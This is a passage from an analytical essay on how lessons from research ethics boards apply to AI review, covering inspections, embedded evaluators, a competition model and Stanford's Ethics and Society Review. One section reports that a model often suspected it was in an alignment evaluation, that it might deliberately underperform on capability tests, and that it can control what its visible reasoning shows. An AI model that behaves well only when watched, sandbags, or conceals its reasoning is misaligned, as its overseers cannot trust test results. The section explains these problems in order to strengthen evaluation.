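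Reviewers can easily manipulate this figure if they calculate it themselves. *Is Your Ethics Committee Efficient?* (Adams, Kaewkungwal and colleagues, 2014) describes a committee at Mahidol University in Thailand that counts its approval rate and the ethical issues it raises as outcomes of review, though both depend on the committee's own choices. Applicants can also distort the figure by including an obvious flaw that they are happy to remove. An outsider could compare the submitted version with the final one and judge whether the difference would matter to the people affected. Even then, a low figure could mean that reviewers are careless or that applicants have learned to submit safer proposals, and seeded cases would help to show which.

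Published reasons let outsiders check whether reviewers considered the main danger and whether they treated similar cases alike. AEREO is developing a system of "precedent" that would let ethics boards consult earlier decisions, much as courts do. In 2021, its members published a pilot study of ways to summarise decisions. Rosenfeld argues that variation can be a sign of good review if a board explains which facts made the difference.

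Reasons can turn into standard paragraphs, though, especially if reviewers write them after making up their minds. "The committee considered the risks and found them acceptable" could go into any file. A more useful explanation would include the worst plausible harm, the evidence that made it acceptable and what would have changed the decision. According to Rosenfeld, boards have instead been moving toward very short minutes because they worry about privacy and lawsuits.

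When something goes wrong, investigators can trace it back to the approval. In 2002, a 47-year-old man died during a Texas trial of an antipsychotic drug, after 22 days of fever, severe diarrhoea and other symptoms. According to Kutz, the drug's warning label listed some of these side effects, but the board hadn't made sure that participants knew about them. The reviewers could have found that risk before anyone took the drug.

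Other cases are much less clear. Between 2004 and 2009, the American SUPPORT trial compared higher and lower oxygen levels in premature babies, both within the professional guidelines of the time. Fewer babies in the lower-oxygen group developed an eye disorder that can cause blindness, but more of them died. In 2013, the health department's Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) found that the consent form approved by the lead university's board had left out reasonably foreseeable risks, including the higher risk of death. OHRP then paused enforcement while it worked out how to define "reasonably foreseeable". Ten years later, it was still finalising guidance on the definition, according to GAO.

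Investigators who know how a study ended may overestimate how predictable the result was. An organisation can reduce this bias by giving new reviewers the original file, mixed with files from studies that went well, without telling them the outcomes. Tracing incidents also works only if people report them, and an organisation that punishes reviewers for every incident will probably hear about fewer.

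### How rarely inspectors look

Outside inspectors could run these tests, but in the United States they don't visit most ethics boards often. Between the 2010 and 2021 fiscal years, the FDA carried out an average of 133 inspections a year, covering about 13% of the organisations it oversees. OHRP completed 88 inspections in the same period, of which only 29 were routine and the rest followed allegations. At that pace, it would take almost 700 years to give each of the roughly 1,640 organisations that OHRP oversees one routine inspection.

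The two agencies also inspect differently. An FDA inspection covers up to three protocols. OHRP sends a team of eight to ten people, who look at 30 to 50 studies and watch one or two meetings. OHRP found violations by boards in 52% of its routine inspections, while the FDA found problems serious enough for official action in 4% of all its inspections. These rates aren't directly comparable, because the FDA figure leaves out lesser violations.

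The FDA's warning letters most often concerned inadequate minutes and missing written procedures, which fits the drift towards paperwork. Some of OHRP's findings related more directly to safety, such as boards approving studies without enough information about the risks.

Both agencies choose boards partly by how many studies they review, but the figures they use are unreliable. GAO found 96 organisations that reported exactly the same number for every board they ran. One organisation with eight boards gave the combined total for each of them, which made it look eight times as busy as it was.

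Accreditation involves more regular visits, but Coleman and Bouësseau (2008) argue in *How do we know that research ethics committees are really working?* that it mostly examines structure and procedure, and so can't answer many of the important questions. In a 2021 survey by the main American accreditor, 73% of respondents thought accreditation had strengthened the protection of participants. But the respondents ran accredited programmes themselves, and only 41% of those invited replied. Federal officials told GAO that there was no evidence that accreditation improves a board's quality.

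Regulators have made some progress since 2023. An FDA assessment completed in May 2024 found that independent boards reviewed about half of the clinical research the agency regulates but made up less than 5% of the boards it had selected for inspection. The agency now plans to visit the busiest independent boards at least every five years. In December 2025, OHRP was still working on a new way to choose boards to inspect and said that staff cuts were slowing the work.

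GAO had also recommended that the agencies consult experts on how to measure boards' effectiveness and then adopt suitable measures. The suggestions included mock protocols, a kind of seeded case. The agencies held several meetings but adopted no new measures. GAO has marked the recommendation as implemented.

### Assessors inside AI companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have recently given outsiders much closer access than an ethics board's inspectors usually get. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, would have access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. OpenAI announced its pilot with four organisations in November.

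Anthropic can't veto the METR team's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's assessors also publish independently, subject to the redactions and delays already described. As written, Anthropic's terms give the METR team more freedom to pursue a problem than OpenAI's assessors have, because OpenAI's must keep to an agreed scope. But Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's arrangement involves more organisations, which may make it less likely that they all miss the same problem.

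Companies have legitimate reasons to redact a review report, which could reveal trade secrets or ways to misuse a model. But the most worrying finding may also be the most confidential, so redactions could hide it. Assessors could make redactions easier to judge by publishing how many there were, what kind of information each removed, and whether the removed text would change their conclusion.

Assessors with broad access could also run most of the tests described above. They could keep the list of seeded products, compare the reviewers' reasons with the original test results, and trace incidents back to the approval. But people who work beside a team for a year may become reluctant to embarrass it. As announced, both arrangements appear to leave the release decision with the company.

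### When the model suspects a test

Ethics committees behaved differently when they knew they were in an exercise, and AI models may do the same. Alignment evaluations test whether a model behaves as its developers intend, for example by giving it a chance to break a rule without any obvious consequences. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports that an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2, an Anthropic model, considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

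Suppose testers run 300 such scenarios and the model behaves well in all of them. By the earlier formula, the highest plausible rate of bad behaviour is about 1%. But suppose the model suspected a test in 96% of the scenarios, and would have behaved well in those regardless of how it behaves when it doesn't suspect one. Then only the other 12 scenarios are evidence about its ordinary behaviour, and with 12 passes out of 12, the rate of bad behaviour could plausibly be as high as 22%.

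That is the worst case, but a model can consider that it might be in a test and still behave exactly as it otherwise would. Testers can compare its behaviour when it mentions a test with its behaviour when it doesn't, though with only a dozen scenarios in one group they would detect only a large difference. A failure remains strong evidence, since a model that breaks the rules when it thinks someone is watching will probably also break them when it thinks nobody is. In a test of dangerous abilities, the model might instead deliberately perform badly, so a low score would also be hard to trust.

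Testers mostly find out whether a model has identified a possible test by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers, but this is becoming less reliable. The institute found that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. A model may therefore identify a possible test without any sign of this in its visible reasoning. The institute concludes that other methods can't yet fully replace reading that reasoning.

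More realistic tests and evidence from real work would both help. Developers often use a new model internally before releasing it, and an assessor with access to records of that use could check what the model did when employees gave it ordinary tasks. The model would be less likely to treat these tasks as tests, because most of them would be real work.

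## How far do lessons from ethics boards apply to AI?

Most lessons from ethics boards about organising reviewers should apply to AI, but the boards' standard for accepting risk is much less useful. American boards weigh the risks to a study's participants against the value of what researchers might learn. People who review AI mostly have to consider risks to the public, who never agreed to take part. American boards are also supposed to ignore many of the harms that matter most with AI.

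### How an AI release differs from a study

Someone who joins a drug trial has usually read about the risks and can leave, but a job applicant may not even know that software has ranked the applications. The AI Now Institute points out in *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) that the organisation that buys an AI system is often not the one harmed by its mistakes, and usually has more power than the people who are. Consent therefore protects far fewer people than it does in drug trials. This makes it even worse for AI reviewers to copy ethics boards' preoccupation with consent forms, and more dangerous to copy their frequent failure to compare risks with benefits.

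One approval can also affect many more people. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerously wrong medical advice to one user in 100,000. A test with 1,000 people has about a 1% chance of including one such user, but a launch to ten million people would harm about 100. The lesson from single-board review that one missed flaw can reach everybody therefore applies even more strongly to AI. Re-review also matters more, because AI systems change more after approval than most studies do.

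Reviewers of AI systems can have better evidence than ethics boards because they can try the system before its release. A team reviewing a homework chatbot, for example, can talk to it. An ethics board has to predict harm from a written plan, because nobody yet knows what the study will find. The board that approved GAO's fictitious surgical device had only paperwork to examine. Careful reading is most of an ethics board's job, but it is a poor substitute for testing an AI system. However, the developer still controls access to the system and often chooses the tests.

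An AI board's refusal is also less likely to be binding. An American university can't run a study that its ethics board has rejected, but a company's AI board may only be able to give advice. In that case, the company could copy an ethics board's membership, forms and meetings and still release a system that its own board had rejected.

Competition further weakens the effect of a refusal. A researcher at another university who wants to run a refused study needs approval under the same federal rules, but a rival AI company may release a similar model weeks after a more careful company holds one back. How much this matters depends on the harm. Fixing a chatbot that encourages self-harm protects its users whatever other companies do. If the danger is that a model can find flaws in hospitals' software, holding it back may only allow time to repair them.

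Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, use a simple model to show how competition discourages restraint in military uses of AI. Each institution chooses a level of restraint, *r*, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). If *R* is the average restraint of its competitors, its payoff with the paper's default numbers is:

0.8(1 − *r*)*R* + 0.3*r* − 0.6*r*²

The first term is the advantage from being less restrained than careful competitors, the second is the benefit to the institution's reputation, and the third is the loss from restraint. The best choice is *r* = (0.3 − 0.8*R*) ÷ 1.2, so if every institution chooses the same level, they all settle at 0.15. Without the competition term they would choose 0.25. Competition therefore reduces restraint in this model, but restraint would be low anyway because the loss from it is large. The numbers are invented and only illustrate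 the mechanism. A rule that bound every institution could set restraint at any level, but a veto inside one company would not bind its competitors.

### The rule against weighing long-range effects

American ethics boards "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained" in a study as part of its risks, according to *Criteria for IRB approval of research* in the eCFR, the government's online copy of the regulations. The same paragraph requires boards to count the importance of the knowledge as a benefit, so they weigh a study's possible value to society but not the long-range harm that applying its findings could cause.

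Suppose researchers want to train software on old hospital records to predict which patients need extra care. A board can consider the risk that someone will identify a patient in the records, and the value of directing care to those who need it most. It isn't supposed to consider the risk that the finished software will lead hospitals to direct care to the wrong people.

Something like this happened with an algorithm that American hospitals and insurers used widely. Elisa Hurley, who ran an organisation for research ethics professionals, describes the case in PRIMR's *AI and the “downstream” risks of research* (2022). The algorithm's designers used patients' past spending to estimate their medical need. If two people are equally ill, but one spends $10,000 a year on care and the other spends $6,000 because they struggle to get appointments, an algorithm like this ranks the first as needier.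 Black patients spent less because they had less access to care, so the algorithm underestimated their needs.

Changing the rule alone wouldn't have prevented this. Hospitals used the algorithm to manage patients' care, not for research, so it didn't have to go to an ethics board, as Brian Jackson of the University of Utah explains in Relias Media's *IRBs Are Reviewing Artificial Intelligence Research, Outside Expertise Needed*.

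Much AI research also escapes review. Hurley notes that many companies fall outside the regulations and that research on public posts or records without names is largely exempt. The federal advisory committee SACHRP reached a similar conclusion in 2022 recommendations published by HHS. It expected that even AI research that did need review would usually count as minimal risk. It also thought most boards would interpret the rule as barring them from considering harms to groups, such as profiling or the reinforcement of existing bias.

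There are good reasons to keep the rule. If boards could weigh any future effect, members could block a study of policing or immigration because they disliked what politicians might do with the results. Board members also have no special skill at predicting how a discovery will be used in ten years.

Two smaller changes avoid that problem but leave most of the gap. SACHRP's *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* recommends that boards also reduce risks to people who are exposed to a study but are not its subjects. That would cover a pedestrian near a test of a self-driving car, but probably not one hit by the finished product years later. The University of Washington now requires review of some AI research on records without names, because someone might work out whose they are. This protects the people in the records, but not the patients on whom hospitals later use the software.

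### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

In 2020 Stanford University created a separate review for the harms that its ethics board couldn't consider. Stanford's institute for AI research, HAI, enforces the review by withholding grants until researchers complete it.

In *ESR*, Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) describe the first year of the review, which several of them helped create. Researchers submit a short statement with their grant application, covering risks to society as a whole, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. They must also explain how they will reduce those risks, a requirement Stanford added because early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely.

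After HAI picks the proposals it wants to fund, at least two academics from different fields read each one and rate their concern from 1 to 5. The panel meets to discuss the most worrying proposals, then either clears each proposal or asks the researchers to respond. It can recommend against funding, but HAI makes the final decision.

The panel reviewed 41 proposals in the first year. It asked for a response on all six large grants and ten of the 35 small ones, and eventually supported them all. One large project was developing AI tutors. The panel asked whether schools would use them to replace teachers, and whether software rewarded for keeping students engaged would neglect those most likely to drop out. The researchers agreed to design the tutors for classrooms with a teacher present and to test them with diverse groups of students.

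The panel achieved less with a project on detecting stress at work, which employers could use to spy on their staff. The researchers mostly addressed how they would protect data during the study. The panel eventually accepted their promise to explain the system's privacy features, and why they mattered, in every paper. That might influence other developers, but it wouldn't stop an employer from misusing a commercial version.

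Of the 35 lead researchers on the small grants, 23 answered a survey. Of those, 58% felt that the review had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to go through it again. Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure researchers' attitudes beforehand and that a few people had applied partly because of the review. The survey is decent evidence that researchers will tolerate this kind of review and sometimes change their plans, but it doesn't show that the changes prevented harm.

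By November 2024, the review had covered more than 160 proposals and $67 million in funding, according to Stanford HAI (2024). Bias came up in 80% of HAI's projects, deliberate misuse in 61% and worsening inequality in 60%. Because these risks are so common, they could go on a standard form.

A form was not enough in the case of a team building software to predict whether new chemicals were toxic, who realised that someone could use it to find poisons. The team promised to publicise the proper uses and monitor how people used the software, but the panel wanted stronger measures. After consulting officials, companies and other scientists, the team decided existing guidance was inadequate and asked the panel for more help. This led Stanford to develop a framework for dealing with the misuse of AI in biomedicine.

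Stanford planned to check researchers' commitments in their yearly grant reports, but its 2024 account includes no figures on how many kept them. The process would also be hard to run at a company's scale. About 15 panellists reviewed the first year's 41 proposals, with at least two reading each one. At that rate, Microsoft would need roughly 900 panellists for its 2,500 yearly product reviews.

Reviewing proposals before funding has a big advantage over reviewing finished papers, because the researchers can still change their data and methods. In 2021, according to *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026), the AI conference NeurIPS made several acceptances conditional and rejected one paper on ethical grounds, but by then the researchers had already done the work.

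### Should AI companies have their own ethics boards?

The best argument for copying ethics boards is that they can block research. Sahoo and colleagues cite them as evidence that a binding veto can work in a high-risk field. They want universities, funders and other institutions to have committees that could stop certain uses of AI research, with triggers set in advance, a right of appeal and protection for people who object. They warn that without a veto, an institution may treat a well-documented discussion of the risks as a substitute for changing its decision. The same argument applies to a company that can ignore its ethics team's reports, however good they are.

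However, a company board is only as independent as the company allows. Phoebe Friesen, a bioethicist at McGill University who studied how well the ethics-board model suits AI in health research, told Relias Media that many of the technology industry's new boards are "advisory, internal, and hidden from public view". Companies had adopted only some features of university boards. Friesen and colleagues recommended in 2021 that boards have clear authority over approval and make decisions transparently. Publishing decisions would let outsiders see how often a board required changes, but the company could still appoint agreeable members.

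Friesen and colleagues also recommended that risk and uncertainty, rather than the label "research", should determine what gets reviewed. Under that rule, the hospital algorithm could have gone before a board. The main difficulty is that somebody has to judge the risk before the review starts, and federal agencies' disputes over the "high-impact" label show how easily that judgment can go wrong. The rule would also send boards many more cases. Ferretti, Ienca and colleagues (2020), in *Big Data, Biomedical Research, and Ethics Review*, considered it unclear whether ethics boards should oversee research on very large datasets at all.

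The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, wants to strengthen research ethics committees. It has proposed that researchers submit statements about their work's effects on society and that committees review high-risk AI projects at several stages. The argument for repeated review is that some dangers become clear only after researchers have chosen their data or seen what a system can do. But each stage takes time, and England's committees already fill most of their places for full review.

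### The case for drug-style approval

The AI Now Institute argues that AI regulators could learn from how the FDA approves drugs, though it doesn't take a position on whether the United States needs a new AI agency. A company can't sell a new drug until it has satisfied the FDA, so it has a strong reason to pay for good evidence. Over time, doctors and the public have learned a lot about how drugs work because of this requirement. AI developers mostly choose their own tests, which often check for dangers without establishing whether the product is useful.

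Safety reviewers also need to know whether a product works, because they can't decide whether a risk is worth taking if nobody has measured the benefit. Drug companies agree with the FDA in advance on the outcomes that will count as success. For the sepsis warning system, the outcome might be the number of deaths rather than the share of correct alarms, since an accurate alarm is useless if nobody responds to it.

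This approach suits a particular application much better than a general-purpose model. As AI Now acknowledges, nobody can list every use of such a model in advance, so nobody can test whether it is safe and effective for all of them. The FDA's powers are also weaker once a product is on the market, and an AI system may keep changing after release. Doctors and insurers provide a second check on drugs by refusing to prescribe or pay for them. Hospitals could similarly refuse to use AI systems if they had the evidence.

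AI Now quotes Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, who say licensing would lead to "technological stagnation". AI Now accepts that the FDA's requirements reduce competition and that company fees can give the industry influence over its regulator. These drawbacks are serious if every office chatbot needs approval, but much less so if only products such as the sepsis system do.

In 2024 AI Now wrote that AI companies faced no requirement comparable to drug approval. The US government has since shown that it can keep AI models off the market, by holding back GPT-5.6 and forcing Anthropic to withdraw two models. But the FDA requires drug makers to show that a drug is safe and effective, while the threshold for the government's AI framework is classified.

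### The case against copying ethics boards

Some critics think ethics boards are a bad model for any kind of review. *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science* (2016) calls the American system "deeply and inherently flawed", partly because boards whose meetings were recorded so often failed to compare risks with benefits. *The ethical aspects of exposome research*, a review of research into environmental causes of disease, cites an argument that ethics review unduly impedes improvements in human health. The Institute for Progress makes a similar complaint.

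The best argument against ethics boards is that the harm from delay is easy to see, while the benefits of review are still unproven after half a century. Patients may die while a board considers a useful treatment, and nobody has shown that review saves more people than the delay harms. Delaying the release of an AI system that detects cancer earlier could also harm patients.

The lack of proof that ethics boards work is weaker evidence against them than it sounds, because hardly anyone has run a study that could have found a benefit. Still, advocates of AI review should have to show that it works before extending it to thousands of harmless products.

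The critics are most convincing about systems that an organisation can easily switch off. If software for sorting invoices makes mistakes, the company can go back to the old method. Their argument is much weaker for a model that anyone can download, because the developer can't recall every copy.

### Organising reviewers and setting the standard

Lessons about workload, disagreement and delay should carry over to AI because they depend mainly on how people work together. *Beyond Model Readiness* (Legara, Jose and Martinez, 2026) describes an AI project with a kind of delay familiar from multi-site medical research. A large public school system was developing software to estimate young children's body measurements from photographs, so that staff could refer children who might need help. The team collected its first data and built an early model within two months, but collecting data at more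 schools took more than six months longer because the team had to negotiate approval, coordination and access at multiple sites. The school calendar also restricted when the team could work, so better review would have removed only part of the delay.

The standard an ethics board applies is harder to reuse. Suppose a retailer's hiring software saves recruiters 1,000 hours a year but wrongly rejects 50 good applicants. The applicants didn't volunteer, the retailer isn't trying to discover anything, and most of the benefit goes to the retailer. The Belmont Report's principle of justice is still useful because it draws attention to who bears the burden, but it doesn't determine how many wrongly rejected applicants are too many.

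Reviewers of a frontier model might have to compare how much it helps people defend computer networks with how much it helps attackers. A company committee has relevant expertise but no obvious authority to decide for everyone. Sahoo and colleagues would give a veto to the communities most exposed to harm, which would bring in knowledge that experts lack. Someone would still have to decide which communities qualify for the veto and what happens when they disagree.

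SACHRP argued in its recommendations for HHS that many harms from AI research extend far beyond any single institution and that the federal government could deal with them better. If each institution sets its own limits, people's protection depends on which institution they deal with. Lawmakers or regulators could set one limit for everyone, such as a maximum rate of missed sepsis cases, and leave reviewers to judge whether a product meets it. Reviewers would still disagree about difficult cases, as the 12 UK committees did over the trial in premature babies, but they would not each have to decide how many missed cases are acceptable.
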